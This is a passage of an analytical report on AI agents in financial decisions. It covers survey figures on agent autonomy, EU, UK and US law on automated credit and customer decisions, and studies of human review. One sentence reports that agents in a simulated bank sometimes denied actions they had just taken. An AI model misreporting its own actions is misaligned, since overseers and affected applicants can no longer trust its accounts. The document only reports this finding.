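The shares add up to 150%, so many firms must have reported more than one level. For example, a bank with one agent that summarises KYC files and another that restarts failed computer jobs would count in both of the first two rows.

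These levels describe how freely an agent acts, which doesn't always show whether a person judges each case. An agent that supports decisions works at the preparation or recommendation level. But an agent that acts within predefined rules might send Northgate a reminder about a missing document, which involves no decision, or grant any credit limit up to £15,000 without involving a credit manager.

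Productivity and coding agents were the most common among the firms surveyed. Some 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9%, about nine of the roughly 105 firms, expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Of these uses, approving customer outcomes is the closest to granting a loan or opening an account.

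Those 96 firms may still approve some customers automatically. A conventional scoring model isn't an agent, so a lender whose model approves thousands of loans a day could truthfully say that its agents approve none.

The Bank and the FCA say the results cover the participating firms and are not a comprehensive assessment of the industry. Because the firms were answering their own regulators, some may have been reluctant to describe an agent as broadly autonomous.

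### Systems that firms buy

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In the same survey, 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of their internally developed systems, but only 24% had deep knowledge of third-party systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

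This also affects how far to trust the autonomy figures. Suppose a bank buys screening software that clears some alerts before any analyst sees them. If the vendor describes it as a tool for analysts, the bank may report it as decision support without knowing that it makes some decisions itself.

Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, compared with 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Their share of high-materiality systems, those that firms consider to have the most impact on their business, rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53%. Since firms rated about 7% of all systems as high-materiality, it is possible to estimate how often bought and internally built systems received that rating:

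*bought systems = (53% × 7%) ÷ 39% ≈ 9.5%*

*internally built systems = (47% × 7%) ÷ 61% ≈ 5.4%*

In 2024, firms rated about 16% of each kind of system, bought and internally built, as important to them. Bought systems are now nearly twice as likely as internally built ones to get that rating, even though firms usually understand them less well.

The overall share of systems rated high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, but Wraight notes that their number went up, so the drop doesn't mean that firms have withdrawn AI from important work. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered, and most of the additions were less important. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all systems, and no other area accounted for more than 11%.

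Customer checks probably depend on vendors more than most work does. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, third parties supplied 64% of the AI use cases in risk and compliance, almost twice the average for all areas. In 2026, 54% of firms said they had difficulty applying their usual model risk rules to vendors' models, according to Wraight, and 34% said limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI.

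### Two figures of 2%

The 2% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey was a share of AI use cases, not of firms, so it can't be compared with the 2% from 2026.

The 118 firms that took part in 2024 reported that 55% of their use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but people oversaw critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, these figures mean that about 13% of all use cases were semi-autonomous. However, the Bank's report is inconsistent about the unit, because the text refers to use cases while a chart label refers to firms.

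To see how much the unit matters, suppose 100 firms have 2,000 AI systems between them.

| Fully autonomous systems | Share of systems | Share of firms with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40, all at two firms | 2% | 2% |
| 40, one at each of 40 firms | 2% | 40% |
| 2, one at each of two firms | 0.1% | 2% |

If the industry had moved from the second row to the third, the number of autonomous systems would have fallen by 95%, from 40 to two, but both surveys would still have reported 2% of firms. The share also wouldn't change if the same two firms went from two systems to 40. AI systems are spread about as unevenly across real firms as in the example. In 2026, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer.

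The surveys also measured different technologies. The 2024 figures cover all AI. The most common type was gradient boosting (models such as XGBoost), with 32% of use cases. The 2026 figure of 2% covers only agents. A fraud model that blocks card payments by itself could count as fully autonomous in the 2024 figures but wouldn't count in the 2026 figure.

### Agents outside Britain

Adoption looks lower worldwide. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI. This includes 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had reached one of the two more mature stages, "scaling" and "transforming". Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions.

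AI was at the pilot stage or beyond in credit risk modelling at 54% of firms, and in fraud detection at 57%. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they don't show how many lenders have agents assessing borrowers. The 54% includes both firms that have used machine-learning scores for years and firms that have only begun testing them. It also doesn't show whether the model's output decides applications or goes to an underwriter.

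The survey covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, but the adoption figures come from only 352 of them: 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. The others were AI vendors and regulators. Fintechs made up 58% of the industry sample, far more than their share of the world's lending. If traditional institutions had 90% of the weight, adoption of agentic AI would be about 46%.

Firms may also mean different things by adoption. More than half of the industry respondents spend under $100,000 a year on AI, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that firms at that level of spending still report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. A small lender can do useful work with a cheap subscription to a language model, but its "scaling" may involve a few employees and one agent, while a large bank might use the same word for a system that handles thousands of files a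 day.

The difference between 52% worldwide and 80% in Britain is hard to interpret for the same reason. The British survey counted agents that only support decisions, and it covered only financial firms in one country with a large banking industry. The Cambridge survey asked firms to place themselves on a maturity scale. British firms may be ahead, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

### How 2% and 93% can both be true

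Cybersecurity Dive reported in June on a third survey, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those firms had given them "some level of autonomy". CIO Dive later shortened this to 93% of firms "giving the agents autonomy", which seems to contradict the British survey's 2%.

Both figures come from *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that promotes security in cloud computing and AI. The report divides respondents whose organisations use agents into four levels. The last column of the table converts these figures into shares of all respondents, including those whose organisations don't use agents.

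| Autonomy | Share of agent users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None: people make all decisions | 7% | 4% |
| Limited: AI performs tasks under active human oversight | 55% | 34% |
| Conditional: AI acts independently in low-risk cases | 33% | 20% |
| High: AI acts independently for critical actions | 5% | 3% |

The 93% includes every organisation except those in the first row. In more than half of that 93%, people actively oversee the agents' work, which few readers would expect when told that agents have autonomy.

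The merchant's credit agent shows how one system can fit both surveys. The agent collects Northgate's records and recommends a £10,000 limit, which the credit manager has to approve. In the British survey, this would count as decision support, well short of broad autonomy. In the American survey, it could count as limited autonomy, because the agent performs tasks under a person's oversight, and the merchant would then be part of the 93%. The merchant's automation share is zero in both cases.

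The two surveys found roughly similar shares at the highest level of autonomy. In the American survey, 3% of all respondents reported high autonomy, and in the British one, 2% of firms reported broad autonomy. Among agent users only, the shares were 5% and about 2.4%. The definitions aren't identical, and both results depend on very few answers, from two firms in the British survey and perhaps ten or eleven people in the American one.

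The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 340 individual professionals, not 340 firms, so several employees of one large bank could have taken part. It recruited them between January and March through its membership, partner organisations and industry events. Some respondents worked for cloud providers, regulators or professional associations. The group advises treating the results as a guide to direction, not a precise measurement of the industry.

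The survey's definition of agents also included simple task-oriented bots, which makes the 62% hard to compare with other surveys. Eleven percent of respondents didn't know whether their organisation used agents.

According to the survey's press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), Anjuna commissioned the report. Anjuna sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits when banks worry about how much freedom their agents have. That is a reason to check how the report arrives at its headline figure, but the report publishes the full breakdown. It also gives a more useful figure of 38% for conditional and high autonomy together.

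The survey also asked what organisations used their agents for. Among those with agents, 63% used them for customer service, 41% for fraud detection and anti-money-laundering monitoring, 22% for credit underwriting and risk analysis, and 20% for regulatory compliance. About 14% of all respondents therefore used agents for credit. But the survey doesn't break down autonomy levels by use, so the organisations with highly autonomous agents may be using them to monitor computer networks while people approve every loan.

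### What companies disclose

Large banks usually publish how many employees have AI tools or how much they spend on them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives several examples. JPMorgan reports that more than 200,000 employees use its LLM Suite, a set of language-model tools, and has allocated $1.2 billion to AI this year. Bank of America has more than 210,000 employees using its generative AI assistant, and Citigroup offers its own tools to more than 150,000 employees in 80 countries. BNY, another American bank, counts its AI agents and has hundreds of these "digital employees", according to CIO Dive.

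These figures are evidence of wide use, but they are a poor measure of how many decisions are automated, because an analyst who asks an assistant to shorten an email counts the same as one who has it draft a credit memo. The number of digital employees is also a poor measure, because a bank can divide the same work between five agents or fifty.

Summaries of such announcements can also make a project sound more advanced than it is. Cloud Security Alliance says Goldman Sachs's AI software engineers have been "deployed" among the bank's 12,000 developers since the middle of last year, but the CNBC headline it cites calls the project a pilot.

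A few companies publish the share of decisions or loans they automate. The clearest examples are Upstart, which reports 91% of loans, and Atradius, which reports 70% of credit limit applications. Each company chose its own definition, and both rely mainly on conventional models. Automation is also a selling point for both, while a bank that decides most of its business loans by hand has little reason to announce it.

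### The decisions nobody counts

The surveys measured how many firms use or are piloting AI, not what share of decisions is automated. The closest figures for credit are the 54% of firms that are at least piloting AI for risk modelling and the 22% of agent users that have agents in underwriting. The closest figure for customer checks is the 41% with agents in fraud detection and anti-money-laundering monitoring, which combines checks on new customers with monitoring of existing ones. None of the three surveys has even a rough equivalent for supplier risk, because they covered financial services and not, for example, a carmaker's purchasing department.

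Two banks could give the same survey answers about deployment, purpose and autonomy but automate very different shares of their decisions. Suppose each receives 10,000 applications for business accounts a year and has one agent that can accept low-risk customers without human approval. The first bank limits this to sole traders with no alerts, and its agent accepts 300 applications, or 3%. The second includes most small companies, and its agent accepts 8,000, or 80%.

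Adoption can also rise while the share of decisions that are automated stays the same. If every bank in Britain gave its credit analysts an agent to draft memos, the share of banks using agents in lending would reach 100%, but no more decisions would be automated.

A survey could measure the automation share by asking each firm how many final decisions on credit, new customers and suppliers it made in the last three months, and how many took effect without a person judging the case. It should ask about approvals and refusals separately, and about the money involved. Many firms would struggle to answer. In the British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but DIGIT reports that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring of their systems.

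## What the law requires of the person in the process

In the European Union, a bank needs a legal ground to let software alone refuse someone a loan. Britain now permits most such refusals if the lender offers certain safeguards, while the United States requires lenders to give reasons but not to involve a person. Most of these rules protect individuals, so Northgate, as a company, has fewer rights than a self-employed metalworker who does the same work.

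Suppose Weber is such a metalworker. She trades in Germany under her own name and applies online to a bank for a €20,000 loan.

### Automated refusals under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers Weber's application because it protects individuals rather than companies. Article 22 gives her the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

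The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *Case C-634/21* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, despite the word "right", and that a firm can breach it even if nobody complains. The bank may therefore automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with Weber, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if she explicitly consents.

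Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let Weber "obtain human intervention", give her point of view and contest the decision. The bank therefore has to involve an employee only after it refuses her, and only if she asks. If it automatically refuses 3,000 people in a month and 2% of them ask for a person, employees will review 60 cases and none of the other 2,940.

It is debatable whether automation is ever "necessary" for a loan that an employee could have approved. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle this in lenders' favour by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary even where a person could have made it, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). A later draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The digital rights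 network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but must still negotiate with the European Parliament. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### When a score counts as the decision

The 2023 case limits how far a bank can avoid Article 22 by buying a credit score and having an employee make the final decision. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its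 customers made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases". The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

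A lender can have an officer approve every refusal and truthfully report an automation share of zero, while the company that supplies its scores makes automated decisions in the legal sense. That company then needs one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and how often officers follow the score is by itself a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Suppose an officer refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If those 95 also had unpaid debts and falling incomes, the officer might have refused them without seeing a score. Applicants with low scores but otherwise good files are a better test. If the officer refuses nearly all of them too, the score effectively determines the decision.

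The case was about a number, not an agent's written recommendation, but the judges gave "decision" a broad meaning. The same reasoning could plausibly apply when an outside company's agent advises the bank to refuse Weber, if the bank almost always takes such advice.

### Explaining an automated decision

When Article 22 applies, Weber can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 ruling about D&B's Austrian business, Case C-203/22. According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of D&B's automated credit assessment. The information D&B later gave her, including her score, showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

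The CJEU held that the customer had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. D&B had to describe, in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

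Explaining a credit decision is fairly easy with a scoring model. Suppose the bank's limit is a 20% chance of default. Its model puts Weber's chance at 22%, but would have put it at 17% if she hadn't missed a payment in March. The bank can tell her that the missed payment put her over the limit.

An agent's decision is harder to explain. A log of its forty database queries is the kind of step-by-step description the judges rejected. A paragraph of reasons from the language model would be easier to read but might not describe what the agent actually did. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents sometimes denied taking actions they had just taken. The bank handling Weber's application could instead rerun it with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes. It would have to run each version several times, since the answer might also change by chance.

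D&B had also invoked trade secrets, but the court ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation on that ground alone. The company must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The Dutch data protection regulator consulted this year on guidelines for such explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the draft separates general explanations of the process from specific ones. Weber needs a specific one, because a general statement that the bank considers payment history wouldn't tell her that it had mistakenly recorded a payment as missed.

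### What makes human review meaningful

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on how much a reviewer must do for a decision to fall outside it. The Dutch regulator's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. Merely approving the algorithm's output is not enough, according to the summary of the draft in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The final version, from July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

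A credit officer who sees only Weber's score and two buttons can't meet this standard. The officer also needs Weber's accounts, an explanation of the low score, permission to approve the loan anyway, and enough time to review the case. Permission to disagree is of little use if the bank expects a decision every minute. Officers who have all of this may still miss errors.

In August 2026, the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, some for suspected fraud and others for low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replies that its policies include human reviews and says it will appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). PPC Land points out that courts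 have already annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI and sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator, so the Uber fine may not stand. Banks should still take notice, because freezing a sole trader's account on an automatic fraud alert cuts off income much as Uber's deactivations did.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which regulates decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope explains in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

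If a bank adds a human reviewer who really makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to that decision. But the scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies it by its purpose, regardless of who makes the final decision.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, for example by evaluating their finances. An agent that copies figures from Weber's scanned accounts into a table might be exempt, but one that summarizes how reliably she pays probably wouldn't be, even though both do preparatory work.

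Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing the system at Weber's bank must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, lists the developers' other duties, which include risk management, data quality, technical documentation and automatic logs. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for additional criteria covering the reviewers' knowledge and even their moral character, though it is unclear how a bank would test moral character.

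None of these duties applies yet to credit scoring. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in June the Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. The delay is now law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems that reach the market before the new date come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Developers therefore have a reason to release a scoring system in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible, even when changes would make it more accurate.

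### Customer checks from July 2027

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, Regulation 2024/1624, has the strictest requirement for human involvement. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027, and Article 76(5) allows them to use AI and other automated processes in customer decisions on three conditions.

First, the system may use only data the bank obtained through its customer checks. An agent that also used Weber's shopping habits from the bank's marketing database would break this condition.

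The second condition requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. It covers any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the level of checks. If an agent's risk rating automatically moves Weber to lighter checks, that change also needs a person.

Under the third condition, the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. Reports of suspicious activity are an exception, since an explanation could warn a money launderer.

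Article 22 lets a bank wait to involve a person until a refused customer asks for one, but Article 76(5) appears to require a person's involvement in every decision on the list, including approvals. This is hard to reconcile with opening low-risk accounts automatically and having people review only flagged cases. The article does not define "meaningful", so a bank might argue that it is enough for a person to approve low-risk customers in batches. But a person who approves 500 files with one click can hardly ensure that each decision is accurate.

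Compliance may cost less than banks fear. For example, if a bank's agent accepts 8,000 small companies a year without human approval, having an employee spend ten minutes on each would take 1,333 hours, less than one full-time job. The loss of speed would be a bigger problem, because a customer who applies at midnight would have to wait for someone to come to work, and a target like JPMorgan's, of onboarding in less than a minute, would be very hard to meet.

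Clearing a screening alert isn't on the list. A bank could probably let an agent dismiss an alert about a customer who merely shares a name with a general under sanctions, as long as a person then decides whether to accept the customer. That person would need to see which alerts the agent had dismissed and why.

### Reasons and model guidance in the United States

American lenders may use a computer to refuse credit without involving a person, but they have to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. The reasons must also be the ones the decision was based on. If an agent recommended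 refusal because of a court judgment, the lender can't cite low income instead.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that concern discrimination and would not affect the duty to give reasons.

US bank regulators have separate guidance on how banks should manage their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", so banks don't have to follow it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

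Under SR 26-2, people examine the model rather than each applicant. The guidance calls this "effective challenge", which requires experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An expert might find that a scoring model underestimates defaults among the self-employed, but wouldn't review Weber's file.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but the agencies say in a footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for such systems. If an agent calls a conventional scoring model, the guidance covers only the model. The bank would have clear advice on testing the 22% estimate for Weber, but none on testing whether the agent had matched her to the right tax records.

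The agencies also planned a request for information about banks' use of AI. Such a request collects comments but creates no duties, so binding rules for agents would need a further step.

### Britain's 2025 data law

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on automated decisions when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed them from February 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions for an ordinary automated refusal. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

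The lender still has to tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, these safeguards apply when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A British metalworker in Weber's position gets much the same help after a refusal as she does, but Weber's bank has to justify automating the decision, which a British bank usually doesn't have to do.

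Financial firms must also follow the FCA's rules, which generally apply whether a person or a machine does the work. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, considers a future in which agents act for customers within agreed limits. Before it was published, Mills said the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Mills also asked the government to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These proposals have not yet changed anything for rejected borrowers.

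### What a company can ask for

Suppose Northgate sets up a German subsidiary, which then competes with Weber for the same loans, accounts and contracts. The table shows which of the EU rules apply to each if a system makes the decision alone.

| Decision | Weber, a sole trader | Northgate's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan or trade credit | GDPR Article 22, and probably the AI Act from December 2027 | Neither |
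| Bank account | GDPR Article 22, and Article 76(5) from July 2027 | Probably Article 76(5) |
| Supply contract | GDPR Article 22, if losing the contract affects her significantly | None of these |

Article 76(5) is the only provision likely to help the subsidiary. It refers to "a customer", and elsewhere the regulation includes companies among a bank's customers. A bank could argue that the article protects only people because the article's heading is "Processing of personal data", but that argument looks weak, since a bank can hardly check a company without processing data about its directors and owners.

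The line between person and company is less clear for a very small business. If a bank lends to a one-person company only because the owner guarantees the loan, it will probably score the owner as well. The AI Act's duties would then apply to that score, and the owner might have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score leads almost automatically to a refusal.

American law gives companies more protection in one respect, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business credit. A company with annual revenue of $1 million or less has broadly the same right to reasons as a consumer. A larger company, or a company of any size applying for trade credit, can get written reasons if it asks within 60 days of hearing the decision. If the steel merchant and Northgate were both American, Northgate could find out that the merchant had refused it credit because of another company's court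 judgment, but it couldn't require a carmaker to explain why it had lost a supply contract.

British companies have no such right under the data law. A director can ask D&B what it holds about the director personally, but the answer won't explain why Northgate's rating fell from 4 to 8.

### Tighter rules or general ones

The case for tighter rules starts with this gap. Northgate can lose a loan, a supply contract and its trade credit in the same month because of a false record, and people who lose their jobs as a result are harmed just as a refused borrower is. A bracket-maker with ten employees also has little more bargaining power against a bank than Weber does. Voluntary guidance offers limited reassurance because four-fifths of the British firms that answered the regulators' questions on agents already use them, and most firms lack deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy.

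Detailed rules can go out of date before they apply. EU lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, then postponed its high-risk duties two years later because the technical standards weren't ready. A rule that an analyst must read every document in a KYC file might make sense now but could later force banks to keep a slower and less accurate process. Regulators can also punish serious failures without AI-specific rules, as the FCA did when it fined Starling over incomplete sanctions screening.

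Both arguments have some force, but the second applies mainly to rules about how a system works. The EU had a rule on automated decisions in its 1995 data protection directive, long before language models, and courts now apply its successor to modern credit scoring. A duty to give reasons and correct mistakes has remained useful because it doesn't depend on the technology. Lawmakers could extend its protection to companies that lose credit, an account or a supply contract because of an automated assessment. American lenders already have to give companies reasons for refusing credit, which suggests that the duty is workable. Requiring a person to judge every case is much more expensive, and its value depends on how well people review the system's output.

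## How well human review works

Suppose an agent recommends refusing Northgate £10,000 of trade credit because D&B's file wrongly attributes a court judgment to it. Every refusal needs approval from the merchant's credit manager. To catch the mistake, the manager needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the agent, the skill to interpret it, the authority to grant the credit anyway, and an employer that won't punish disagreement. If even one is missing, the manager may approve the refusal.

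| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Time | The manager reads a two-line summary and moves on |
| Independent information | The manager sees only the summary, in which the judgment looks genuine |
| Skill | The manager opens the court record but doesn't think to compare the address on it with Northgate's |
| Authority | The manager notices the error, but only a director can reverse a refusal, and the director is away |
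| Freedom to disagree | The manager could grant the credit but would get the blame if Northgate didn't pay, while nobody gets blamed for following the agent |

In all five cases, the merchant's records show that a person reviewed the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overrides don't hurt the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they finish.

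### The arithmetic of time

A reviewer who handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the bank adopts an agent that raises capacity twentyfold and the same reviewer still opens every case, the reviewer will have 36 seconds for each at full capacity.

*time per case = 28,800 seconds ÷ 800 cases = 36 seconds*

Some of the increase does not reduce the quality of review. If the reviewer used to spend nine of the 12 minutes collecting documents and three weighing them, an agent that does all the collecting lets the reviewer handle 160 cases a day, four times as many as before, and still spend three minutes weighing each one. Beyond 160 cases, the reviewer has less than three minutes for each, and at 800 cases only 36 seconds.

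The reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each of 760 cases, which would leave more than five and a half minutes for each of the other 40. But the reviewer would have to recognise each of those 40 within 20 seconds, and the refusal of Northgate would look routine.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Financial firms also worry that staff will forget how to step in manually, which Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* lists among the main risks in this year's Cambridge survey.

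### Loan officers who can overrule a model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trade credit experiment run with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for sellers like the steel merchant. (Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.) Credit2B's model gave each customer a score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of 428 sellers a slider for adjusting these to reflect their own expertise and private information.

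Sellers with the slider saw greater improvements in how well their customers paid and in those customers' later credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very obscure private companies, with no public accounts or social media presence. When sellers were competing hard for a customer, discretion made credit risk worse but brought in more orders. The model is now old, and a current one might find more information about obscure companies.

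*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender to small businesses that let a model decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023, when it brought loan officers back. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

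The sample contains 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan the researchers estimate the lender would have earned by following the model. But the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. They also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, so much of the gain came from lending more rather than choosing better borrowers.

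The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms. This may make the officers' decisions look better than they were, because a smaller loan is easier to repay, although the model's higher interest rates would have the opposite effect.

The average gain was only 0.21% of the amount lent, and it varied a lot. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each situation than on other loans.

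| Situation | Difference, as a percentage of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer notes that the borrower's family will help | +0.46 |
| Officer writes long comments | +0.37 |
| Officer decides during the two busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.47 |

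Deciding at a busy hour was enough to cancel the average gain. The lender also pressured its officers by displaying their progress on a large screen in the meeting room. In July 2024, it began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of past loans. After that, information about families and business prospects added more value, and shared origins did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more harm.

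Wang, Zhang and Lu found in *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) that people and a model evaluated loans better together than either did alone. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the model's reasons. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from correcting fairly few mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them notice when the reasons contradicted each other. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans.

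People did worse than a machine in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human and automated underwriting on 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to one or the other. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In the published version, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones. The experiment didn't test how well people review a machine's decisions, because they made the lending decisions themselves.

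These results fit together if we separate borrowers with complicated finances from borrowers with few records. If a borrower has six existing loans, the facts are all in the data, and a model can weigh them better than a tired officer. But a conversation with a borrower who has few records may reveal information that the model doesn't have. Northgate is partly in this second group, because neither D&B nor the company register has its current order book. A phone call from the credit manager could therefore improve the decision more than a second reading of the agent's summary.

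### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had advice from a generic AI that favoured men and Germans.

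Each banker chose an applicant to lend 100 points to and earned whatever that applicant repaid. The applicants had already decided, in an earlier game, how much to pay back after the loan tripled in value.

| Advice | Average repayment to bankers | Repayment if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The bankers did no better than chance without advice, and advice didn't improve their choices. Across both professions, people chose the applicant the AI strongly preferred only about 55% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a model's advice even when it would help.

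Although the professionals ignored too much of the advice to benefit from its accuracy, it still affected whom they chose. Those without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI adopted its bias and favoured men. Professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the bankers lost by ignoring the AI, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and had no separate test set. The professionals also had no information that the AI lacked, and they couldn't interview anyone. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

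### Reviewing a language model's work

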